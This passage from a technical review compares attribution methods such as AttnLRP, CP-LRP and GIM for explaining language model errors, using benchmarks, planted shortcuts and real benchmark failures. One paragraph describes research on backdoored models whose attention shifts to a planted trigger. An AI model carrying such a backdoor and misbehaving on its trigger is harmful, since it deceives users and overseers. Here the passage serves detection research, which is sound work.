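AttnLRP is far ahead on both Llama models, but on GPT-2 it comes third, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. On BERT-base, saliency narrowly beats it, though the two tie on the top-two measure and AttnLRP is slightly ahead on relevance mass. Gradient×input does little better than chance on GPT-2 and Llama, as it did in the deletion tests on Llama-2.

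Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the results differ so much between families of models that share most of their components. AttnLRP's software comes with advice to use contrastive explanations for GPT-2, but the benchmark used them and AttnLRP still trailed. The benchmark therefore supports AttnLRP for Llama models but gives no reason to prefer it for every transformer. Two of AttnLRP's inventors took part in the study, so the results unfavourable to AttnLRP are probably more trustworthy than the favourable ones.

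ALTI-Logit, the winner on GPT-2, comes from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Since the final hidden state is a sum of block outputs, the logit difference is a sum with one term for each block. In each attention block, the method treats the attention weights and the normalization as constants, as CP-LRP does, and works out how much every position $j$ adds. It then divides this amount among the words whose information the vector at that position contains:

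$$\text{score}_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \Delta^{\ell}_{j}\, M^{\ell-1}_{js}$$

Here $\Delta^{\ell}_{j}$ is what layer $\ell$ adds through position $j$, and $M^{\ell-1}_{js}$ is the estimated share of input token $s$ in the vector at that position. As in attention rollout, the shares come from multiplying one matrix per layer, but the entries are the contributions of each transformed vector to a block's output rather than the raw attention weights. Suppose one layer adds 10 to the logit of "time" through the second position and 4 through the third. If "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter at the third, it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 from this layer.

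ALTI-Logit does not trace the feed-forward blocks' own contributions back to any word. Arras and colleagues extended the method to Llama but left out BERT, for which they would have had to redesign much of it. In their example maps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the special beginning-of-text token. This cannot fully explain its lower rank, because the subject would still be among the top two tokens if only that token scored higher. ALTI-Logit placed the subject in the top two in only 69 per cent of sentences, compared with 88 per cent for AttnLRP.

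On the sign measure, gradient×input scored 0.51 for Llama-3.2-1B, about the same as random scores, while AttnLRP (0.38) and saliency (0.13) scored below random. Saliency is never negative, so it gets the sign right for the subject and wrong for nearly every other token, and its score is the subject's average share of the tokens. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on a false assumption, because a word such as "The" may push slightly towards the right verb form, and an explanation that shows this isn't wrong.

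Labels based on a grammatical rule can still be wrong. The paper that introduced ALTI-Logit used an earlier version of this test, which counted the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even if it belonged to a different verb. After Arras and colleagues corrected this, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was 0.81, compared with about 0.60 in the earlier paper.

### Finding an answer in a passage

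Achtibat and colleagues ran another test of this kind on SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They took the words in the passage that state the answer as the right explanation. They tested Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token is in the answer. Overlap is the number of tokens that are in the answer and have a positive score, divided by the number that meet at least one of those two conditions.

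| Method | Mixtral accuracy | Mixtral overlap | Flan-T5 accuracy | Flan-T5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Last attention map × gradient | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gradient×input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
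| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Random order | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

AttnLRP has the highest accuracy on Mixtral and ties with gradient-weighted rollout on Flan-T5. AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output, has a better overlap than AttnLRP on Mixtral. CP-LRP is nearly as good as AttnLRP on Flan-T5 but much worse on Mixtral. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to Mixtral's additional non-linear parts, including a softmax that determines which of several feed-forward blocks, called experts, process each token.

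Because the model copies its answer from the passage, a method that merely highlighted earlier occurrences of the answer's words would do very well on this task. Success here does not always carry over to other tasks, since AtMan did worse than a random order when Achtibat and colleagues ran their deletion test on film reviews. They describe the passage task as a test of plausibility and acknowledge that it assumes the model relies only on the words that state the answer, an assumption they call "not entirely accurate but sufficient for identifying a trend".

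### The errors these tests leave out

Both tests discard every wrong output. On the agreement task, Llama-3.2-1B chose the right verb form in 95.4 per cent of sentences and GPT-2 small in 91.9 per cent, so Arras and colleagues left about 1,300 and 2,300 real errors, respectively, unscored.

They could not simply have included these errors, because Yin and Neubig's grammar test can misjudge explanations of wrong predictions. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" may have relied on "cabinet", and the benchmark would then count a faithful explanation as a failure. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* offers some evidence that models making such errors give too little weight to the words that determine the correct form. When GPT-2 XL preferred the ungrammatical form, these words tended to contribute less to the logit difference. However, the contributions,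 measured with ALTI-Logit, are part of the logit difference, so some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic.

Human annotators can also miss the word a model relied on when its prediction is correct. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes a classifier that assigned a message to an electronics newsgroup. LRP highlighted the sender's surname, "Kolstad", which a human annotator had not marked as relevant. But 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the collection were in electronics posts, so the classifier had probably learned to use it.

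Poerner and colleagues also found a way to include errors in an agreement test. Whether or not the prediction was right, they asked if the highest-scoring word was a noun with the number that the network had predicted. If a network wrongly predicts "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", a method succeeds by highlighting "cabinet". They tested four kinds of recurrent network, which made about 20,000 errors and 1.4 million correct predictions. The ranges below cover all four networks:

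| Method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.91–0.95 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83–0.94 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.84–0.87 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Gradient×input | 0.59–0.85 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Saliency | 0.22–0.73 | 0.09–0.19 |
| Random word | 0.33 | 0.12–0.13 |

LRP beat both gradients and leave-one-out on wrong predictions in all four networks. This is valuable evidence because Poerner and colleagues scored errors separately and did not invent LRP. But the networks were small and older, and the version of LRP tested treats their gates as constants, much as CP-LRP treats attention weights. DeepLIFT, which works like LRP but compares the input with a baseline, did about equally well.

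Even LRP missed in about 40 per cent of the errors. Some of these misses may be faults of the test, since a network can also take grammatical number from a word that is not a noun, such as "few". The scores don't show how often LRP was wrong and how often the network had used something unexpected.

### Planting the cause

One way to remove this doubt is to train a model to rely on a particular word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with classifiers for short film reviews, long film reviews and toxic comments. They enlarged each training set by a fifth, using copies of existing texts with invented tokens inserted at random places. These tokens alone determined the copies' labels. In the simplest design, the label depended on a single token. In another, the token counted only if a second special token was present, and in a third the label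 depended on the order of two tokens.

They then checked that the models had learned these shortcuts. On test texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label, every model trained on the mixed data was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The other words were therefore useless for the task, so a faithful method should rank the planted tokens first.

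Bastings and colleagues tested saliency, gradient×input, integrated gradients and LIME, but not LRP or attention. LIME masks random sets of words thousands of times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For integrated gradients and LIME, it shows one of the better configurations.

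| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

Saliency did best on BERT, even though its scores are unsigned, and gradient×input did worst. The same two methods came first and last on BERT-base in the agreement test, so the pattern seems to be real, but it does not extend to Llama. A method that found an easy shortcut did not always find a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient×input always found a single-token shortcut in long film reviews, but it found only 35 per cent of the planted tokens when the shortcut required two tokens.

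Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero got the same results on BERT as gradient×input, whether it used 100 points or 1,000. This is probably because normalization undoes the shrinking of the embeddings along much of the path from the baseline to the input, so the gradients there differ mainly in length and averaging them leaves the ranking unchanged. Using a mask token as the baseline usually gave better results.

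Bastings and colleagues also tested a variant that is closer to explaining errors, in which the planted tokens contradicted the text's original label. A model that has learned the shortcut then classifies an enthusiastic review as negative. This is a mistake given the text, and its cause is known. They report very similar results for this variant.

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, ranked the methods differently on the same model, BERT. They wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in the gendered words, trained BERT to tell the versions apart, and measured how much of the total attribution fell on those words. Integrated gradients did best, and LIME and a gradient-based form of SHAP were also near the top. *GECOBench* did not include LRP or attention. The disagreement with Bastings and colleagues may come partly from the measures,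 because a method scores higher in *GECOBench* when it concentrates attribution on the right words, while Bastings and colleagues considered only how it ranked the words.

The words that determine the label may also differ from the words the model uses. BERT had already been trained on other text, so it may associate a word such as "kitchen" with women. If it does, a faithful explanation should highlight "kitchen", but Wilming and colleagues would count this as a mistake because they deliberately test whether an explanation matches the data instead of the model. Almost all methods did better on a small network that had never seen any other text, which is consistent with BERT using other words.

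### Planted names that cause real mistakes

Invented tokens never occur in ordinary prompts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used the names of actors instead. They trained GPT-2 to label film reviews by answering "A" or "B", and inserted a name into about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, using one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 per cent when the name linked to negative reviews replaced the original actor's. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 per cent when the name linked to positive reviews was used.

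Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the last layers, which attend strongly to the planted name and push the prediction towards its label. Switching off these heads raised accuracy on positive reviews with the harmful name by 18.5 points, to 81.4 per cent, and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors. This confirms that the heads caused many of the mistakes.

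They turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). It multiplies each attention weight by the attended position's effect on the logit difference between the two labels, a factor that raw attention leaves out, and adds up the results over the heads with the strongest effect. To compare HTA with integrated gradients and LIME, they took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted either the harmful name or a random one, and measured how well the scores on the names separated the two cases. HTA and LIME separated them better than integrated gradients. The harmful name scored higher about equally often with HTA and LIME, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

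Eshuijs and colleagues developed HTA on the same task, so the comparison somewhat favours it. They also ignored the sign of the scores, did not separate reviews the model misjudged because of the name from those it still judged correctly, and did not test LRP.

Planted triggers also occur in security research, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in some heads of such models, attention weights and an attribution based on integrated gradients both shift to the trigger much more than in clean models. It examines heads whose attention is already known to shift, so it does not show whether someone who knew nothing about the trigger would find it. It also does not compare LRP with these scores.

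Planted shortcuts come closest to a test of error explanation because the researcher has put the cause of the mistake into the model and can confirm it by changing the planted word. Sarpong and Commey point out that human annotations alone cannot establish what a model relied on. Arras and colleagues suggest synthetic tasks of this kind to complement their own benchmark. A suitable test for LRP would be to train a Llama model on data in which a name is a misleading shortcut, keep only the prompts where the name changes a right answer to a wrong one, and attribute the logit difference between the two answers.

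Such a test would still cover only errors in which a single word pushes strongly towards the wrong output. The unwanted comma in Qwen3-0.6B's travel plan was a different kind of error, because the instruction against commas had too little effect. To test the methods on this kind of error, one would have to train a model to ignore an instruction and then check whether each method gives that instruction a score near zero.

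## Should relevance pass through the attention weights?

The two LRP variants handle attention weights differently. CP-LRP treats them as constants, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. AttnLRP is meant to explain that too, by also sending relevance to the queries and keys. An ordinary gradient also passes through both the values and the attention weights, but it doesn't correct for double counting.

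Achtibat and colleagues argue that freezing the weights makes explanations less faithful. In their example, a question about the 1922 Everest expedition, AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct token in the passage. CP-LRP assigned much of the relevance to the special token at the start of the text and also highlighted words such as "Context" and "attracts", which they consider irrelevant. But this is a judgement about a single map, and it tests plausibility more than faithfulness. For image models, they recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters, because the gap between the two methods is small. In their deletion test on one image model, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and a version of CP-LRP with the same γ-rule scored 6.06.

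Passing relevance through the attention weights loses some of it, because the hidden bias of the softmax absorbs relevance. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applied AttnLRP to an image transformer but used CP-LRP's rule inside the attention blocks, because this conserved relevance substantially better. Jantsch and colleagues used LTP, which shares AttnLRP's softmax rule, to measure the loss in a language model. On 200 factual statements, the biases absorbed about 2.3 per cent of the relevance per layer. At the words, the total relevance differed from the logit by 73 per cent on their measure, compared with 101 per cent for gradient×input. Such a loss may not change the ranking of the words, but a score can no longer be read as a share of the logit.

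Jantsch and colleagues also varied the split. Their method ranked input words best when 50 to 70 per cent of the signal went through the values and the corresponding factor in the feed-forward blocks, but it ranked individual heads and neurons best at about 20 per cent. They chose an equal split as a compromise. If the best split depends on what is being ranked, the equal split in AttnLRP is a reasonable convention rather than a fact about the model.

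### One product, two explanations

You and colleagues show that the equal split also depends on the order in which a network does its arithmetic. Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, its last step is 6 × 4, so the 6 and the 4 each receive a relevance of 12. The 12 assigned to the 6 is then split equally between the 2 and the 3, which receive 6 each. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 instead of 6.

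| Method | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, either order | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out assigns 24 to each factor because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, assigns 8 to each. LRP violates implementation invariance here, as in the tanh example, although the two networks have the same gradients.

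Attention contains a product of this kind. Without the softmax, a head's output is a product of queries, keys and values, and software can multiply either the queries and keys first or the keys and values first. Some models use such linear attention because it needs less compute on long texts. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values if the software multiplies the queries and keys first, but half to the queries if it multiplies the keys and values first.

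You et al. built a small classifier of handwritten digits in both ways, with the same weights, so both versions gave identical outputs. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each produced the same maps for both versions, but the AttnLRP maps of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. AttnLRP also had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, at 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients disagreed with leave-one-out too, with a correlation of −0.37, so a method can satisfy the axiom perfectly and still be a poor guide to the effect of removing a pixel.

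In an ordinary transformer, the softmax is between the two multiplications, so their grouping is fixed and AttnLRP gives one definite answer for a Llama model. But the example shows that the values get half of the relevance, and the queries and keys at most a quarter each, only because the multiplication by the values comes last. CP-LRP depends on a similar choice, since it gives all the relevance to the factor it does not freeze.

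The failure can be much worse in image classifiers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how to add two neurons that leave a network's function unchanged but make LRP assign nearly all relevance to parts of the image that have no connection to the output. This works because the LRP rule used there counts only positive contributions. The ε-rule that LRP uses in language models keeps both positive and negative contributions, so the relevance shares of the two added neurons should cancel.

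Earlier work solved a similar problem with batch normalization, a common step in image networks, by merging it with the layer before it and then applying LRP. You et al. suggest treating larger parts of an attention block as a single unit in the same way. This would work for a product of three numbers, because the rule Achtibat et al. derived gives each of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the relevance if the network multiplies them all at once. Nobody has yet derived such a rule for a whole attention block, including its softmax.

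### Which variant predicts the effect of removing a word?

You and colleagues then compared both variants with leave-one-out on BERT-base, using versions trained to classify short film reviews (SST) and long ones (IMDB). BERT is a good place for this comparison. Its feed-forward blocks contain no products of two factors, so the variants differ only in the attention heads. To remove a token, the researchers blocked all attention to it and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They computed the correlation between these changes and each method's scores for every review and averaged the results. They also ran a deletion test in both orders of removal:

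| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On short reviews, CP-LRP correlates with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP scores slightly better in the deletion test. On long reviews, their correlations with leave-one-out are almost equal, and CP-LRP scores better in the deletion test. Both methods do much better than rollout and integrated gradients in all of these comparisons.

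AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 on SST is probably too small to matter. You and colleagues also combined the two methods, using AttnLRP's rule in some layers and CP-LRP's in the rest. With AttnLRP's rule in the first two layers and CP-LRP's in the other ten, the deletion score rose to 0.95, above both pure variants, and the correlation was 0.53. However, this was one of more than thirty mixtures they tried, and on IMDB it did no better than CP-LRP alone.

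They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. On SST, using CP-LRP's rule in just the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while using it in just the first six raised the correlation only to 0.29. On IMDB, by contrast, the correlation was highest, at 0.30, with CP-LRP's rule in the first seven to nine layers, and using the rule only in the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

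You et al. suggest two reasons why relevance might be misassigned at the softmax. The first is that LRP may treat the softmax's default output as evidence, but this criticism fits the older LRP rules better than AttnLRP. The second, which is more serious for AttnLRP, is that when several match scores are large and similar, each can matter a great deal, but the slope of the softmax at that point hardly reflects this.

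### Is leave-one-out the right standard?

The results on BERT favour CP-LRP if leave-one-out is the standard. The case for using leave-one-out is that it depends only on what the model computes, not on how the network groups its operations, and that users can act on its results.

The table also contains evidence against leave-one-out. On the long reviews in IMDB, it scored 3.14 in the deletion test, less than half as much as either LRP variant. This comparison is a little unfair, because You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 tokens in the deletion test but only single tokens for leave-one-out. Still, a long review usually expresses the same opinion many times, so removing one word often changes little even if the model relied on it.

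Relevance passed through the softmax can still agree with the effects of single interventions. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces the output of one attention head and reruns the rest of the model. Across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.80 on sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was close to arbitrary. Among the heads that had an effect, it was 0.905. The task differs from scoring words in a review, but the result suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't always give correlations as low as the 0.22 on SST.

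### When either word would do

In *GIM*, an earlier version of their paper on circuit localization, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) point out that attention self-repair affects removals as well as gradients. When a head attends to the same information at two positions, either position can replace the other, so only removing both changes the output.

A small example with invented numbers shows how each method handles this case. The prompt contains "Australia" twice and one filler word. The query at "is" equals 1. Each mention of "Australia" has a key of 5 and a value of 1 in favour of "Sydney", and the filler has a key and value of 0. The attention weights are therefore 0.498 on each mention and 0.003 on the filler, which gives a logit difference of 0.997.

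| Method | Each mention of "Australia" | Query at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| GIM | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Removing it alone | 0.003 | 0.33 |

Removing both mentions lowers the logit difference by the whole 0.997, about 300 times as much as removing one. Leave-one-out would therefore give "Australia" almost no relevance to the error. The backward methods avoid this mistake because they still pass relevance to both mentions through the values.

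The result for the query is the reverse. If the query were zero, the head would attend equally to all three words and the difference would fall by 0.33. An earlier word such as "capital" may have supplied that query, and leave-one-out would then detect the word's influence, because removing it changes both match scores at once. CP-LRP assigns the query no relevance by design. AttnLRP is meant to explain the head's attention, but here it assigns the query only 0.004. Passing relevance through the attention weights therefore helps least when a head attends to several copies of the same information.

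Edin and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by removing a head's two largest match scores, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2-1B, on a fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They estimated these effects from gradients inside the head and did not rerun the later layers, because other components might have compensated there. The experiment shows that redundancy is common within heads, but it does not measure how much this redundancy changes the model's answers.

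### What GIM changes

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) runs the model normally and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax with a temperature of 2, which means dividing all match scores by 2, and uses the resulting flatter weights to calculate the gradient.
- It treats the divisor in each normalization as a constant, as both LRP variants do.
- It halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does with its uniform rule.

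GIM is therefore close to the gradient form of AttnLRP, but it uses a flatter softmax and the ordinary slope of each activation function instead of the ratio of output to input. Achtibat and colleagues had already proposed a higher temperature for the final softmax over the vocabulary, whose slope vanishes when the model is very confident, but they did not test it. Edin and colleagues apply the idea inside the attention heads.

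In the example, the temperature changes the weights to 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The filler word, which has a different value, now gets more weight, so the effects of the positions cancel less completely. The gradient at each mention's match score rises from 0.0017 to 0.019. The method is a heuristic that works only if flattening the weights shifts weight to positions with different values, and it uses an attention pattern that the model never produced.

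To test GIM on input words, Edin and colleagues used seven models and six datasets of questions with yes-or-no answers. They multiplied each method's gradient by the difference between a word's embedding and that of a space, then replaced words with spaces in order of their scores. The table shows comprehensiveness on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as a fraction of the original output:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
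|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Gradient×input | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

GIM and AttnLRP perform similarly, and mostly much better than the other methods. On sufficiency for the same task, GIM did better than AttnLRP on four of these five models. Edin and colleagues found that GIM was best in most combinations of model and dataset, and that AttnLRP was ahead in several. They give no AttnLRP results for the two Gemma models. On the smaller Gemma model, integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness on FEVER than GIM (0.47 against 0.42).

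CP-LRP does poorly here, especially on Llama-3.1-8B, but this may have little to do with attention. Edin and colleagues describe the method as freezing only the attention weights and the normalization. If so, it still counts the products in the feed-forward blocks twice, unlike AttnLRP and GIM. The test by You and colleagues on BERT avoids this problem, and CP-LRP was at least as good overall in that test.

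GIM's individual changes work much better together than alone. For Llama-3.2-3B on FEVER, gradient×input scored 0.53. Freezing the normalization alone gave 0.52, halving the products alone gave 0.62, and raising the temperature alone gave 0.41. All three together gave 0.75, and the first two gave 0.76 when the softmax was left unchanged (a temperature of 1). On the other models, the higher temperature changed the FEVER score by 0.02 or 0.03, except on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where it lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.51.

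Nearly all of GIM's advantage on this task therefore comes from the two changes it shares with AttnLRP, and very little from the one that addresses self-repair. Across all datasets, Edin and colleagues report that the higher temperature helped most models, particularly Gemma-2-2B and the Llama models. They could not explain the exception, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, though they note that its gradients were about a hundred times larger than those in the other models. They chose a temperature of 2 by testing Gemma-2-2B on two of the six datasets, including FEVER, and they acknowledge that the temperature may help for reasons unrelated to self-repair. They used only examples that every model had answered correctly, so none of these results come from errors.

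### Single removals, joint removals and shares

Edin and colleagues defend giving credit to redundant components with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and both are responsible for his death even though either shot alone would have killed him. They add that a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed should get no credit for the original output. If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the shooting in Sarajevo and later died of cancer, we would not say that cancer was also a cause of his actual death.

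This is an argument for explaining the run that produced the error, as LRP does, rather than a changed run. But a developer who wants to prevent the error also needs to know about the backup. If the model still produces "Sydney" after one mention of "Australia" is removed from the prompt, that result is useful information about the model, even though it is little evidence of what caused the error in the original run.

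The methods therefore disagree partly because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of a single removal, which CP-LRP approximates better on BERT. Deletion tests measure the effect of removing many words together, and which of the two variants does better on them depends on the model and the text. LRP divides the score of the original prompt into shares, and no removal experiment can fully determine the right shares. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, for example, all the removals have the same effect, but this doesn't tell us whether to divide 24 equally among the factors or credit each factor with all 24.

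For an error with several redundant causes, scores that divide the credit into shares are the best starting point. Suppose a document repeats a false figure ten times and the model copies it into a summary. Leave-one-out may assign each copy almost no credit. LRP would assign each copy about a tenth of their joint credit, so a less important word that occurs only once could still rank above them. One should therefore add up the copies' scores before comparing them with other words' scores, which makes sense for shares but not for leave-one-out scores. CP-LRP is sufficient for this if the copies affected the output through their value vectors. It cannot find a word that made the model attend to the figure, and AttnLRP may assign that word too little credit.

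We can test the explanation by removing the whole group of words at once. We can't try every group, because even 20 words form more than a million groups, but the scores can help us choose which ones to try. If the error disappears only when all ten copies of the false figure are gone, the figure caused the error, even though removing a single copy doesn't fix it.

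## Tests on real errors

Most of the tests described so far used correct answers, older networks or mistakes that researchers had planted. Tan and colleagues instead collected errors that language models made on standard benchmarks, and compared AttnLRP, CP-LRP and a gradient method on some of them. This appears to be the most direct comparison of relevance propagation and gradients on real errors.

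### Finding the first wrong token

Tan and colleagues gathered 926 failures of Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas. In GAIA2, the model operates simulated apps, including a calendar and a file system. MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Failures | Kept for analysis (%) | Average input length (tokens) |
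|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8 | 54 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0 | 12,374 |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7 | 116 |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6 | 169 |

Contrastive attribution needs one error token and one contrast token, but a failed answer may run to hundreds of tokens. To find the error token, Tan and colleagues used four large language models to identify the first token in each answer that led it towards a wrong result. On the benchmarks other than GAIA2, for which they give no agreement figures, at least two of the four models chose the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 per cent. Human annotators then checked the choice and corrected it where necessary.

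For the contrast token, they went through the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that point and took the first that would correct the answer. If none would, they tried the ten highest-ranked tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and as a last resort they chose a token by hand.

Most failures did not pass this step. About two thirds of those from IFEval and GAIA2 had no single token that would repair the answer. On EvalPlus, the procedure had already excluded 43 per cent because it found no clear error token. Tan and colleagues also discarded answers that never ended and errors with a small logit difference, which left about 200 failures. In each of these, changing one token lets the model finish correctly. They are probably easier to explain than errors that build up over several steps or come from missing knowledge, so good results on them may not extend to the other four fifths of the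 failures.

### Sixty failures, three methods

For the comparison, Tan and colleagues drew 60 failures at random from the four benchmarks. They ranked the input tokens by each method's scores and masked them, starting with the highest-scoring, until the error token was no longer the model's first choice. They also measured how concentrated the scores were, using the Gini coefficient (last row), which is 0 if all tokens get the same score and 1 if a single token gets the entire score.

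| | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens masked, on average | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Failures in which the error token gave way (%) | 100 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Share of attribution on the top ten tokens | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Both LRP variants needed about half as many tokens as the gradient, which failed altogether in two of the 60 cases. On average, masking the two words that LRP ranks highest is enough to stop the model from making the mistake.

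But the gradient baseline is weak. Tan and colleagues cite the work that introduced saliency maps, and elsewhere they describe this method as the size of the gradient. If they used it in that form, its scores have no sign, so some of the highest-ranked words may have opposed the error. Masking those words makes the error more likely, as in the worked example with "Sydney". The missing sign alone could explain the gradient's two extra tokens. Tan and colleagues did not test gradient×input or integrated gradients, which have signs, or any method based on attention. Gradient×input did worse than AttnLRP in most earlier tests on large models, so it would probably have done worse here too, but those tests mainly used correct answers.

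The test also counts a failure as fixed when the model drops the wrong token, whatever it writes instead. If we mask "Australia" in "The capital of Australia is", the model will probably stop answering "Sydney", but it has no reason to answer "Canberra". A stricter test would require the contrast token to become the first choice. Tan and colleagues also don't report results for masking words in random order or masking the most recent words. Masking the last word before the error could often change the next token even if that word had nothing to do with the mistake. As in any deletion test, a masked prompt is unusual text, which may add to this effect.

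The difference between 1.7 and 2.0 tokens is too small to decide between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Tan and colleagues call it marginal and acknowledge that either variant would have suited their purpose. They add that the gap was also small in the original tests of AttnLRP, but in the deletion tests it was small only for the image models.

The concentration scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that always gave its whole score to the first word of the prompt would appear perfectly concentrated. The differences between methods are also small compared with the variation between failures, since the share on the top ten tokens has a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.19 across failures for each method.

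### The forbidden comma

One failure shows how hard it is to judge such explanations by eye. The prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, with no commas allowed. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Tan and colleagues chose "and" as the contrast token. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both LRP variants gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas", and AttnLRP focused on them more sharply. Tan and colleagues conclude that the gradient was less faithful in this case.

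This conclusion rests on plausibility. A good reader would use the words "not allowed" and "commas", but the model broke the rule, so it may have made little use of them. "Shakespearean" could easily have made a comma more likely, because writers in that style often put one after an opening phrase. If it did, a faithful explanation should highlight that word.

Tan and colleagues describe the same failure in two ways. In their main analysis, it is their example of an ignored instruction, because AttnLRP gave "commas" no negative score in Qwen3-0.6B. In their comparison of methods, they report that AttnLRP gives "commas" high importance. Both descriptions can be true if the score was high and positive, which would mean that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. The model would then have reacted to the word but not to the prohibition. Tan and colleagues do not print the score, so this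 is only a possible reading. Deleting "commas" and measuring the logit difference again would test it. The difference should fall if the word promoted the error and stay about the same if the model ignored the instruction. Repeating the instruction might help if the model ignored it, but if the word promoted the error, the remedy would be to rephrase the instruction without "commas".

### Ignored words and misleading words

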